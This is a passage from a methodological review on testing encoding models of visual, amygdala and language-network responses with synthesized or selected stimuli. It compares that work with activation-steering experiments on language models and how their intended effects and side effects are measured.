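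| Study and target | Recordings behind the models | Check on the synthesized images |
|---|---|---|
| Shinkle and Lescroart, visual regions | People watching film clips | fMRI in two people, then in four whose data had not shaped the images |
| Chen and colleagues, visual regions | Eight people viewing photographs | A second encoding model |
| Chen and colleagues, amygdala | The same eight people | fMRI in six new people |
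| Jang and Kragel, amygdala | Twenty people watching a film | Encoding models |

For the visual regions, Chen and colleagues used one encoding model of each person to guide the search and a second, built on a different image network, to score the results. The second model predicted stronger responses to the synthesized images than to the best photographs for most people and regions. This gives some protection against images that score well only because of a quirk in the first model. But if both models were trained on the same person's responses to photographs, they may make the same mistakes.

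The researchers also report that the synthesized images reflect individual differences. Pairs of people whose most effective photographs looked alike tended to have similar synthesized images, with a correlation of 0.80 in FFA. The second model chose the photographs for that analysis. When the researchers ranked the photographs by measured brain responses instead, the relationship was significant only in FFA.

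The amygdala experiment was a direct test in which six new participants each saw 325 images twice, in five sets of 65. One set contained photographs with a predicted response near zero. Two sets were synthesized by altering those photographs, one to raise the response and the other to lower it. The last two sets contained the photographs with the highest and lowest predictions among 72,000. The images meant to raise the response did so (p < 0.001), but the images meant to lower it did not reduce it significantly (p = 0.088). Responses to the two synthesized sets did not differ significantly from responses to the photographs with the highest and lowest predictions, respectively, so searching a large collection worked about as well as synthesis.

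The result supports the models' predictions in new people, but the main analysis averaged the six participants' responses before comparing images. It is therefore better evidence that the effect would hold for more images of these kinds than that it would hold for more people.

Jang and Kragel's conclusions about synthesized images depend entirely on their models, which predicted amygdala activity poorly. The average correlation between predicted and recorded activity was about 0.05, compared with 0.22 in early visual cortex. The held-out test was also easier than a new film would be, because they split each person's data into five parts at random, so moments close together in the film could fall in both the training and test data. The models' output did vary with how pleasant people had rated photographs from two public collections, so the models captured something relevant to emotion. But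 with models this weak, an image that maximizes their output is still a hypothesis about the amygdala, and testing it requires scanning people while they view the image.

The same shortcut is attractive with other recording methods, because models are easy to query. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) optimized images mainly against models of EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp, and added two tasks with human participants.

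### Sentences that drive or suppress the language network

Most tests of generalization have used pictures. Two fMRI studies on language come closest to the text that interpretability researchers use, and one of them also used only new participants.

In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) studied the language network, a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond selectively to language. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences. The researchers averaged the responses across the network and the five people to get one number per sentence, then fitted a linear model to predict this number from the activity of GPT2-XL, a language model released in 2019. On held-out sentences, the predicted and measured responses had a correlation of 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

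The fitted model then ranked about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts. The researchers picked 250 with very high predictions and 250 with very low ones, so they used the model to select stimuli, not to write them. The "drive" sentences were often odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will." The "suppress" sentences were plain, such as "We were sitting on the couch."

New participants read both kinds together with ordinary sentences. One experiment presented the sentences in random order, and a second grouped them into blocks by kind.

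| | Mixed order | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| New participants | 3 | 4 |
| Drive sentences, compared with ordinary ones | 85.7% higher | 12.9% higher |
| Suppress sentences, compared with ordinary ones | 97.5% lower | 56.6% lower |

The same team's second experiment replicated the direction of both effects with different people and a different design, but the increase was less than a sixth as large. The 86% figure is therefore best treated as specific to one design and three people.

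The mixed experiment also shows how well the model's predictions held up outside the usual range. Predicted and recorded responses had a correlation of 0.43 across all 1,500 sentences, compared with 0.30 for the 1,000 ordinary sentences alone. Including the unusual sentences widened the range of responses, which raises a correlation even if the errors stay the same size. To correct for this, the researchers treated the model's predictions as the true responses, added as much noise as they had found between participants, and recalculated the correlation. This gave a ceiling of 0.62 for all the sentences and 0.39 for the ordinary ones. The model reached 69% of the ceiling with the unusual sentences included and 77% without them, a small loss for such a large change in the stimuli.

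A further test, in which the researchers used the model's gradient to alter random sentences, went worse. This method is closer to how vision researchers make an MEI. In two participants, the sentences altered to drive the network raised its response by 57%, but those altered to suppress the network failed to lower its response. Many of the altered sentences resembled lists of familiar words, and the data used to fit the model included nothing like them.

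The team also looked for a simple description of the sentences that the network responds to most strongly. Sentences to which GPT2-XL assigned lower probability drew stronger responses, with a correlation of −0.30 between log probability and response among the ordinary sentences. Grammaticality and plausibility each explained some further variance. Surprise alone accounts for part of the effect. To show that the full model explains more than surprise does, one would compare its drive sentences with sentences chosen only for being improbable, much as Walker and Sinz compared MEIs with linear receptive fields.

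### Stories that test a verbal explanation

Tuckute's team described the preferred sentences after finding them. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, instead started with a description and used it to make the stimuli. Of all the brain experiments, theirs is most like testing a written explanation of a unit in a language model.

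The researchers began with 20 hours of fMRI recordings from each of three people listening to stories, and fitted encoding models to predict each voxel's response from a language model's activity. For a given voxel, they found the phrases of one to three words with the highest predicted responses. A language model summarized these phrases as a short explanation, such as "food preparation". It then wrote stories in which each paragraph centered on the explanation for a different voxel, and the same three people read them in the scanner.

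The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people and compared each voxel's response to its own paragraph with its response to all the others. The response was higher in 41 of the 51 voxels, compared with about half expected by chance. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations. They estimate that the largest possible increase was between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations in most voxels, so the explanations achieved roughly 30% to 50% of that. The participants had listened to the original stories but read the new ones, so the explanations also held when the task changed from listening to reading.

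Before scanning, the team had used a language model to judge whether each paragraph matched its explanation, and the encoding model to predict whether the paragraph would drive its voxel. Nearly all paragraphs did well on both checks, but the scores poorly predicted which voxels would respond. Success in the scanner had an average correlation of −0.05 with the explanation match and 0.19 with the encoding model's prediction. Studies rarely measure how well a check by another model predicts brain responses, and this result supports caution about synthesized images that have been tested only on models.

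Agreement between two encoding models of the same voxel, each built on a different language model, was a better guide. When the two models ranked phrases similarly, the voxel was more likely to respond as predicted. Text unlike the stories used to fit the models produced weaker effects, which is consistent with the failure of the word lists.

Running the generated text through an artificial network would be the experiment on one of its units, whereas for Antonello's team it was only a preliminary check.

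An explanation can pass the test without being the only one that fits. Many voxels also responded to paragraphs written for related explanations, such as directions and locations. One voxel's explanation was "birthdays", but the researchers suspect that it prefers social gatherings in general. A story about a wedding could settle the matter, because the voxel would respond to a story about birthdays under either explanation.

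They tried to resolve a similar ambiguity in three regions that all respond to places: RSC, the parahippocampal place area (PPA) and the occipital place area (OPA). Paragraphs written for any one of them drove all three. The team then searched for explanations that would drive one region and suppress the other two. "Location names" worked for RSC and "unappetizing foods" for PPA, but "spatial positioning and directions", which was meant to drive only OPA, still drove all three. Unpleasant food can separate PPA from its neighbors, but it isn't a sensible summary of what a place area does. These results come from one participant.

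The same search can also test whether regions are alike. Antonello and colleagues looked for text that would drive one of the five regions of the language network while suppressing the average response of the others, and found none in two people. This agrees with Tuckute and colleagues, who found correlations between 0.47 and 0.83 among the five regions' responses to individual sentences. But as Antonello and colleagues point out, a failed search is evidence of similarity only if the method would have found a difference that existed. There is some reason to doubt that it would have, because it failed to isolate OPA.

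### Who and what the experiments have sampled

These experiments measured many neurons, voxels and stimuli in few individuals. Walker and Sinz used five mice, Bashivan's team three monkeys, and Antonello's team three people. Recording more neurons in the same animal doesn't make up for having few animals, because those neurons share the animal's history and any problem with the session. Samples this small can establish that an effect exists, but they provide little information about how common it is. If only 37% of the population would show an effect, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.37³) that all three participants in a study show it. With six participants, the same 5% chance corresponds to an effect that 61% of the population would show.

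The evidence also comes mostly from vision, and there is reason to expect worse results elsewhere. Feather and colleagues propose using the match between two animals as the standard for judging models. By this standard, models of mouse visual cortex do about as well as models of primate IT. Models also come close to the standard in the entorhinal cortex of rodents, which is outside the visual system. But the best models of primate dorsomedial frontal cortex fall far short, and there is a clear gap for human responses to sound. Success in V1 or V4 is therefore a poor basis for expecting equally good models of areas involved in planning or decisions.

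Most of the subjects only watched, listened or read. The mouse foundation model paper lists this as a limitation. Removing the module that tracks running and pupil size lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.8%, but the mice had their heads held in place and had no task, so behavior had little opportunity to matter. The mice in the recordings that Lima and Beyeler used are an exception because they moved freely.

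A less visible limit is that these studies select neurons that are easy to predict. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports recordings of 29,608 neurons in mouse V1 but analyzes only the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeated images. Walker and Sinz selected even more narrowly, and Antonello's team tested only voxels that their models predicted well. This selection is reasonable because testing a noisy neuron takes many more repetitions. But selecting neurons that respond reliably to images is likely to exclude cells that respond mainly to movement, reward or the animal's internal state.

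The selection changes what a success rate means. If 49% of the recorded neurons were tested and a model's images drove 80% of those, the experiment would have shown the effect in 39% of the recorded neurons. The untested neurons might behave the same way or might not respond to any image. Antonello and colleagues partly addressed this problem by examining other voxels with the same explanations as the targeted ones. Responses rose there too, by 0.14 standard deviations compared with 0.19 in the targeted voxels. This makes it unlikely that the result came from a lucky choice of voxels, but the check doesn't cover voxels that their encoding models couldn't predict. In an artificial network, noise usually isn't a reason to exclude any units, so researchers can test a random sample.

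## How strong and how selective control has to be

Even among the neurons that researchers test, the success rate depends on how they define success. The experiments described so far mostly tested whether an image raised a neuron's firing significantly more than a comparison image did. A model can pass that test even if the effect is a fraction of the predicted size, or if the image excites neighboring neurons just as much. To treat control as evidence for a model, researchers have to specify how large the effect should be and how much else may change.

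*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, by Guy Gaziv, James DiCarlo and three colleagues, measures both the strength and the selectivity of control. The aim was to let the other sites respond to each image as they normally would, whereas the 2019 V4 experiment aimed to quiet them. Gaziv and colleagues therefore started from ordinary photographs and altered them so slightly that the changes are hard to see.

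### The two-day experiment

On the first day, a monkey saw 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, twice each, while implanted electrodes recorded from IT. The researchers kept the recording sites that responded reliably, usually about ten. Each site picked up several neurons. Overnight they fitted an encoding model built on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the kind of network that gave Prince and colleagues better control. They used the model to alter a new set of photographs, usually 50. On the second day they showed the monkey the originals and the altered versions in random order, typically 40 times each.

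To find an alteration, the computer took about 5,000 small steps that reduced this quantity:

(1 − predicted intended effect / 1,000)² + 1,000,000 × max(0, predicted side effect − b)

The first term falls as the intended effect grows toward a target of 1,000, which no image can reach, so a larger effect is always better. The second term is zero while the predicted side effect stays within a budget b, and enormous above b. When Gaziv and colleagues set the budget to zero, they could not use the model to find any alteration that worked, so they allowed a side effect of 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations.

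### Measuring intended effects and side effects

Firing rates differ too much between sites to compare directly, so the researchers expressed each response in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to about 50 natural images. About 95% of a site's normal responses fall within a range of 4σ. The researchers also transformed the data to remove correlations between sites, so that a change that merely follows those correlations counts for less.

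Suppose that an experimenter records three sites and wants to raise only site A. The responses, in σ above or below each site's average, might be:

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Altered photograph | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Change | 3.0 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The last row is the change vector Δ. Let u be the target direction, written as a vector of length 1, and n the number of sites. Then

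on-target effect = Δ · u

off-target effect = |Δ − (Δ · u)u| / √(n − 1)

Here u is (1, 0, 0), so the on-target effect is 3.0. The remainder, (0, 0.6, −0.8), has length 1.0, and dividing this by √2 gives an off-target effect of 0.71. The on-target effect is about 4.2 times the off-target effect.

If the goal had been to raise A and B equally, u would be (0.71, 0.71, 0). The same responses would then give an on-target effect of 2.5 and an off-target effect of 1.3, a ratio of only 1.9. An experimenter who chose u after seeing the responses could point it along Δ and always report an off-target effect of zero. The measures are therefore meaningful only if the experimenter fixes the target in advance.

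Noise can make the measured on-target effect too high or too low, so these errors tend to cancel across images. The off-target effect is a length and can't be negative, so noise produces an apparent side effect even where there is none. To correct for this, Gaziv and colleagues estimated the noise from repeated presentations and subtracted its square from the square of the measured effect. For example, a measured side effect of 0.5σ with noise of 0.3σ becomes √(0.25 − 0.09) = 0.4σ.

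They also calculated the off-target effect after averaging the change vectors of all the photographs. If a second photograph changed site B by −0.6 and site C by 0.8, the side effects in the example would cancel completely. This calculation is relevant if later brain areas combine IT's signals over a second or two, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

### Results in three monkeys

The main results come from six experiments in three monkeys. In one of them, the researchers altered 50 photographs to target three of seven sites, one at a time. The targets' activity rose by an average of 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ. The first site fired 54 to 294 spikes per second to the original photographs and an average of 514 to the altered ones. The third site's average of 152 was still below its strongest response to an original photograph, 164, so not every large shift took a site outside its normal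 range. Each site's activity changed little when another site was the target.

Four experiments tested more general directions, which combined up to five of ten sites. The typical on-target effect was 2.7σ. It exceeded the off-target effect by 153% for single images and by 393% when the researchers averaged over images first.

These margins depend on dividing the off-target effect by √(n − 1), which makes it describe a typical site's change instead of the total. The figures for single images imply an off-target effect of about 1.1σ. With ten sites, the undivided effect would be three times as large, or about 3.2σ, which is more than the intended effect of 2.7σ. The divided figure is the right measure of how much the alteration disturbed a typical other site, but the total is more relevant to how far the whole population ended up from the intended state. Neither figure covers the rest of IT,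 which contains roughly 10 million neurons.

The typical effect of 2.7σ also depends on the choice of directions, because it comes mostly from those the model predicted would be easy. The researchers used the model to rank 637 possible combinations of sites by predicted effect within the budget. In three of the four experiments, they tested the eight combinations with the largest predicted effects and the two with the smallest. The fourth experiment sampled evenly across the ranking.

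Almost all the goals involved raising activity. Gaziv and colleagues report that lowering it usually had weaker effects, but they base this on preliminary work and model predictions, not a full experiment. This fits the failed attempt to suppress the human amygdala. One likely reason is that a neuron that fires little in response to the original image can't fire much less.

The researchers also simulated ordinary viewing, in which the eyes move several times a second. They photographed 12 scenes with a phone and cut eight pieces from each to imitate the successive places where the eyes would land. Each piece appeared for about 180 milliseconds, with a 20-millisecond gap before the next. The researchers aimed for 11 patterns of activity across six sites that together spelled "MIT", and the letters were recognizable in the recorded changes. The typical on-target effect was 2.9σ, compared with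 3.2σ under the usual laboratory conditions. But the monkeys kept their gaze on a fixed point, and the researchers had prepared all the images beforehand. A device for free viewing would have to compute each alteration before the eyes moved on.

### Predicted and achieved effects

The model's ranking of directions from easy to hard broadly matched the monkeys' responses, but the model generally overpredicted the on-target effect and underpredicted the side effects. The achieved on-target effect of 2.7σ is near the bottom of the 2.5σ to 8σ range that the model typically predicted in simulations. Three of the experiments tested only the directions the model ranked easiest and hardest, so their results don't show that it can rank those in between.

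Gaziv and colleagues consider several possible reasons for the shortfall: each monkey's visual system may have peculiarities that no single network captures, the network may be a poor model of every monkey, or the fitted connection between network and recording sites may be inaccurate. To test the last possibility, they simulated the recording sites with units from their own network and fitted a model to those units, so the network was correct by construction. The ratio of intended effect to side effect was still a fifth of what was predicted, even when they fitted the model on as many images as ImageNet contains. A shortfall therefore shows that the complete encoding model is inaccurate, but it does not show that the underlying network is wrong.

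The experiment suggests that researchers who use control as evidence should state the target and the predicted size of the effect before the test. Afterward, they should report side effects on the same scale as the intended effect, and say how far the intended effect fell short of the prediction. Suppose two models each raise a neuron's activity by 2.7σ, after one predicted 3σ and the other 8σ. A significance test would not distinguish these results, although only the first model predicted the response well.

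The right threshold depends on the claim. If the claim is that an image is the neuron's best stimulus, the response should at least match the strongest response to a natural image. If the claim is only that a feature raises the neuron's activity, a smaller effect is enough, provided it clearly exceeds the changes elsewhere.

### Steering a language model

Interpretability researchers run a similar test when they steer a language model. They add a direction d to the model's internal activity h while it processes text:

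new h = h + αd

The number α sets the strength of the steering. The direction may belong to one feature of a sparse autoencoder, or it may be the difference between the model's average activity on texts with and without some property. If someone explains a feature as "formal tone", and steering with it makes the output more formal, this supports the explanation. As in the monkey experiments, how much support it gives depends on how much more formal the text becomes and what else changes.

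An altered photograph changes a monkey's neural activity through what the animal sees, so some input can produce the new state. Steering changes a model's activations directly and may create a state that no prompt can produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for a random steering direction and a realistically initialized model, the probability that any prompt produces exactly the steered activity is zero, and extends the result to trained models. The steered state may still be close to one that a prompt can produce, but the further it is from such states, the less a steering experiment shows about how the model uses the feature when it reads ordinary text.

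Steering can also have severe side effects. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool that selects and adjusts sparse-autoencoder features to produce a requested behavior. They asked two Llama models 171 exam questions while steering them toward 14 behaviors, such as being humorous or concise. In the smaller model, the average behavior score rose from 2.8 to 3.3 on a five-point scale, but accuracy fell from 64% to 46% and the coherence score fell from 4.6 to 2.2. Asking for the behavior in the prompt raised the behavior score less, to 3.0, but did not reduce accuracy or coherence. Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, also found lower coherence under steering (49.3) than under prompting (about 88).

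*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) separately scored the intended and unintended changes that steering made to each of a radiology model's reports, and found more unintended ones. That count may overstate the harm, because when the original report was vague and the steered one was detailed, the added detail counted as an unintended change.

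### Putting both effects on one scale

Many steering studies report the intended effect and the side effects in ways that readers can't directly compare. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) divides the improvement on the target by the improvement that was still possible, but reports side effects as the root-mean-square change in the other scores. If steering raises a target score from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers every other score from 0.90 to 0.85, the intended effect is 0.05/0.10 = 0.50 and the side effect is 0.05, although every score moved by the same amount. Siu and colleagues chose not to divide side effects in the same way because that would exaggerate small changes on tests where a model already scores highly. But a reader who compares the two numbers would overestimate how selective the method is.

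*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 2 on expressing the intended concept, addressing the instruction and fluency. The table shows average changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-2B model for three methods: a prompt written for the concept, adding the difference between average activities, and A-PSR, which uses a trained direction whose strength varies from token to token. The other languages were Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

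| Method and language | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompt, other languages | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Difference of averages, English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Difference of averages, other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| A-PSR, English | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| A-PSR, other languages | 1.34 | 0.58 | 0.05 |

In English, the difference of averages reduced relevance almost as much as it increased concept expression. In the other languages, the gain was the same but the loss more than doubled, so an experimenter who measured only the intended effect would have concluded that the method transferred perfectly. The two scores have the same range, but a point of relevance and a point of concept expression aren't necessarily equally important. A-PSR had a larger intended effect than prompting, but also larger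 side effects. Across 23 methods and eleven side-effect measures, Yang and colleagues found no way of steering internal activity that beat prompting on the intended effect without larger combined side effects.

Some tests of sparse autoencoders measure the intended effect and the side effects in the same unit. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes Targeted Probe Perturbation, in which researchers train a simple classifier for each of several related categories. They then remove the features that matter most to one classifier and compare its loss of accuracy with the average loss of the others. The RAVEL test in *SAEBench* (2025) checks whether an intervention can make a model place Paris in Japan while still outputting French as the language spoken there. Its final score averages success at the intended change with success at leaving other facts alone. This average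 can mislead because an intervention that changes nothing could get half the maximum score by failing the first part completely and doing perfectly on the second. Reporting the two parts separately avoids this problem.

Even with a common unit, researchers still have to decide how to weight different changes. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define side effects as

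(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the original activity, x the steered activity and Σ a matrix of average products of activities on ordinary text. This makes changes more costly along directions in which the model's activity is usually large. The transformation used for the monkeys does the opposite. Take a shift of 1 along a direction whose natural values average zero with a standard deviation of 2. After the monkey transformation its squared size is 1/4, but under the language-model definition its cost is 4. In support of their definition, Nguyen's team report that accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this cost rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 in one model. Gaziv and colleagues leave the effect of their alterations on perception to later work, so we don't yet know which weighting better reflects what matters to an animal.

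### Comparing directions at equal cost

Another approach is to fix the side effect and compare how much intended effect each direction achieves, much as the monkey experiment set a budget. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measures side effects by how far steering shifts a model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences, and sets the steering strength so that every direction causes the same shift. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that equal disruption of neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disruption of other tasks.

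They used this method to compare directions that detect a property with directions that change it. In three models, the direction that best detected true answers changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages did. They had decided in advance that another direction must beat the difference of averages by 10% to count as better. The best gain for truthfulness was 9.6%, which they reported as a failure.

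The same study shows why it is useful to compare the chosen direction with random ones. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the models toward answering "I don't know", the share of such answers rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on questions the models had got wrong with low consistency. Random directions with the same side effect on neutral text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Almost any disturbance would therefore have produced part of the increase, and only the rest is evidence about the chosen direction.

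Testing steering at only one strength can also mislead. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, show mathematically that the effect of steering need not keep growing with strength, and they confirm their predictions on eleven language models. So a weak result may mean that the experimenter steered too little or too much.

### Predicting side effects in advance

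*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to the monkey experiment. The researchers steered three language models toward about 50 behaviors each, and a separate model scored every answer on 67 behaviors from 1 to 4. One of the 67 scores measures the intended effect, and the others measure side effects on the same scale.

Steering one behavior significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering in random directions moved scores by about 0.007. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse. Many side effects are therefore part of the same shift rather than separate failures. If a feature labeled "takes initiative" also makes answers longer and more detailed, "elaborates" may be the better label.

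The side effects often depended on which of two behaviors the researchers steered. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between the two directions can't predict this difference alone, because it is the same both ways.

To forecast side effects without steering, Ong and colleagues used ordinary text to fit a matrix W, which predicts a later layer's activity from an earlier layer's. They also fitted a detector rⱼ for each behavior j. The predicted effect of steering with direction vᵢ is then

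predicted effect on j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

For the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the predicted direction of change was correct 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, although repeated measurements agreed at 0.79 or better. Like the monkey model, the method is more useful for ranking effects than for predicting their size. The scores are also uncertain, because human raters reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of the 15 main behaviors.

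Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, made similar forecasts for individual features. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and scored the side effects of each as the number of later features that changed noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the model's output. Properties measured before steering, such as how close a feature's direction lay to those of other features, helped predict which features would have fewer side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, features predicted to be clean scored 0.21 on new text, while those predicted to be messy scored 0.28. This difference varied between models and was not significant in Pythia-70M.

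Duan's measure divides by the total change in output, intended or not, so a feature with the wrong description could score as high as one with the right description. To test the description, a researcher would have to use it to predict which outputs should change and by how much, then count the remaining changes as side effects.

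## Whether the strongest stimulus describes what a unit does

Researchers who describe a neuron or an artificial unit usually start from the inputs that activate it most. A most exciting input (MEI) can be correct, in the sense that no other image activates the neuron more strongly, and still leave out most of the neuron's behavior. It doesn't show what lowers the neuron's firing or which changes to the image wouldn't affect the response, and a quite different image might activate the neuron almost as strongly.

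### Neurons with a second, suppressive feature

The image that excites a visual neuron most summarizes it fairly well if the neuron stays nearly silent until its feature appears, as visual neurons are traditionally described. But many neurons also fire while the animal looks at a blank screen, and an image can lower this baseline rate as well as raise it. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (November 2026), Nikos Karantzas, Katrin Franke and colleagues examined whether the images that lower a neuron's firing have anything in common.

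They used spike recordings from 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons, from two macaques per area. Each session included 7,500 to 15,000 different images, each shown for 120 milliseconds, and a small set of test images repeated 20 to 50 times. The researchers fitted digital twins and kept a neuron only if the twin's predictions for the test images correlated above 0.4 with the neuron's average responses. In V1, 443 neurons (98%) passed, but in V4 only 205 (52%) did. The V4 results therefore describe the more predictable half of the recorded neurons.

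The twins then predicted each neuron's responses to 1.2 million photographs. Some neurons were sparse, meaning a few images excited them strongly and the rest had little effect. Others had graded responses, spread above and below the baseline. No natural boundary separated the two types, so the researchers chose a cutoff, which put 315 V1 neurons and 168 V4 neurons in the graded group.

For the graded neurons, the researchers synthesized a most exciting input (MEI) and a least exciting input (LEI), the images with the highest and lowest predicted responses. They also selected the natural images with the highest and lowest predictions. The images at each extreme shared a theme, such as a type of contour, texture or color combination. According to a model of human similarity judgments, a neuron's ten least activating images resembled one another about as much as its ten most activating images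 did. Standard models of V1 don't predict this. The least activating images for a simulated simple cell had stripes at its preferred orientation but shifted in position, and those for a simulated complex cell had nothing in common.

To find out how much the two features explain, the researchers measured how similar about 200,000 images were to each V4 neuron's most and least activating images. They then fitted

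predicted response ≈ a + b · (similarity to most activating) + c · (similarity to least activating)

This explained an average of 23% of the variance for graded neurons and 13% for sparse ones. Replacing both extremes with random images lowered those figures to 4% and 2%. Replacing only the suppressive images made the fit significantly worse for graded neurons, so their suppressive feature adds information that the preferred feature doesn't contain, but it made little difference for sparse neurons. The two features together still leave more than three-quarters of the variance unexplained. Noise can't be the reason, because the responses were the twin's own predictions.

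### What an independent evaluator model can confirm

Karantzas and colleagues compared only some of their predictions with recordings.

| Prediction | What they checked it against |
|---|---|
| Which test image drives a neuron most, and which least | Recorded responses |
| Synthesized images at both extremes | An independent evaluator model |
| Natural-looking images at both extremes of a large collection | An independent evaluator model |
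| One monkey's extreme images also strongly affect the other monkey's neurons | Digital twins of the other monkey's neurons |

For graded neurons, the test image with the lowest predicted response reduced recorded firing below the baseline. For sparse neurons, the twin could not identify the weakest image, probably because so many images had almost no effect. This check covers much milder stimuli than the main claims, since the image with the lowest predicted response out of 75 or 150 is unlikely to suppress a neuron as much as the lowest out of 1.2 million.

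An independent evaluator is a separately trained model that scores images produced by another model. The V1 evaluator had the same architecture as the original twin but different starting weights, while the V4 evaluator had a different architecture. With both evaluators, the scores for images from the two extremes fell near the top and bottom of the scores for 200,000 comparison images.

To see what this agreement is worth, let r(x) be the neuron's true response to image x. Suppose the two models share an error c(x) and each also has an error of its own:

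- original model: r̂₁(x) = r(x) + c(x) + e₁(x)
- evaluator: r̂₂(x) = r(x) + c(x) + e₂(x)

A search for the highest r̂₁ favors images for which c and e₁ are large. The evaluator's prediction includes c but not e₁, so it can expose only the part of the overestimate that comes from e₁. For example, if the true response is 10 spikes, c is 4, e₁ is 6 and e₂ is 0, the original model predicts 20 spikes and the evaluator predicts 14. The evaluator reveals 6 of the 10 excess spikes, and only a recording can reveal the other 4.

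Two models trained on the same recordings are likely to share errors, because neither has data on images unlike those the animal saw. Using different architectures should make their errors less alike, since Lima, Beyeler and colleagues found large internal differences between architectures fitted to the same mouse recordings. The V4 check is therefore stronger than the V1 check, though neither replaces recording from the neurons.

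### Suppression in recorded neurons

In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) ran 500,000 natural images through models of macaque V4 neurons. For each neuron, they chose the ten images with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest, which the model predicted would suppress the neuron. In a later session, they recorded the neurons' responses to these images and to hundreds of random ones. For a typical neuron, the median response to the ten images with the highest predictions exceeded 98.5% of the responses to random images. The median response to the ten with the lowest predictions exceeded only 5.5%.

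The worst images also drew less firing than the blank screen that followed them, so they suppressed the neuron, although a rebound after the image disappeared might account for some of this difference. Natural and synthesized images excited neurons about equally, but the natural images suppressed them more strongly. This is a reason for caution about LEIs that only an evaluator model has checked.

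Neither group found a rule connecting a neuron's preferred feature to its suppressive one. V4 neurons with similar preferred images usually had different suppressive images, so a researcher can't infer the suppressive feature from the MEI.

Gondur and colleagues also tested how well the extremes of a neuron's responses predict the rest. They trained small networks to imitate 219 V4 model neurons and tested them on random held-out natural images. With fewer than about 5,000 training images, a mixture of preferred and suppressive images gave better predictions than a random selection of the same size. Preferred images alone gave worse predictions than the random selection. Images synthesized for the two extremes also gave poor predictions, probably because they were too uniform and too unlike natural images. An MEI can thus drive a neuron very effectively and still be a poor basis for predicting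 its responses to ordinary images.

People had a similar difficulty in another experiment. Participants chose which of two images would produce the larger response in a V4 model neuron and learned the right answer after each choice. Those who had first seen both preferred and suppressive examples did best. Those who had seen only preferred examples did about as well as those who had seen none.

For units in ResNet-50, however, people predicted responses equally well with preferred examples alone and with both kinds. But a network trained to imitate the units benefited substantially from having both. Gondur and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects dogs. A model trained only on pictures of dogs may learn small differences between breeds without learning that cats and airplanes leave the unit inactive. Images that don't activate a unit can therefore be informative even when people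 see no common theme in them.

### Many versions of one best image

An MEI also leaves open which of its details matter. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, looked for changes to an image that a neuron tolerates. For each neuron in mouse V1, they synthesized 20 varied exciting inputs. These images x₁ to x₂₀ had to differ from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while each satisfied

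r̂(xᵢ) ≥ 0.85 · r̂(MEI)

where r̂ is the response predicted by an encoding model. They first tried the method on simulated cells with known properties. For a simple cell, it returned nearly identical striped patches, and for a complex cell it returned patches with the stripes in different positions, as it should.

Many real neurons had a property that neither simulated cell had, which the researchers call bipartite invariance. These neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field and a certain texture in the other, but the texture could be any of several patches cropped from a larger area. A single MEI shows only one of these patches, so a viewer could easily assume that the exact position of every spot or line matters.

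The researchers tested the images in a closed loop. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images evoked on average 75% of the response that the MEI did, somewhat less than the predicted minimum of 85%. The mouse's visual system could distinguish the images, since a classifier using V1 population activity could tell two of them apart about 80% of the time (chance was 50%).

Resemblance to the MEI alone did not explain why the varied images worked. Ding and colleagues tested this with two sets of control images that were closer to the MEI, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied images. They also built images to test two simple descriptions of the neurons, one with a movable texture across the whole receptive field and one with a fixed part and a movable part.

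| Image shown to the mouse | Response, compared with the varied exciting inputs |
|---|---|
| MEI with random changes | 55% |
| Natural image patch similar to the MEI | 63% |
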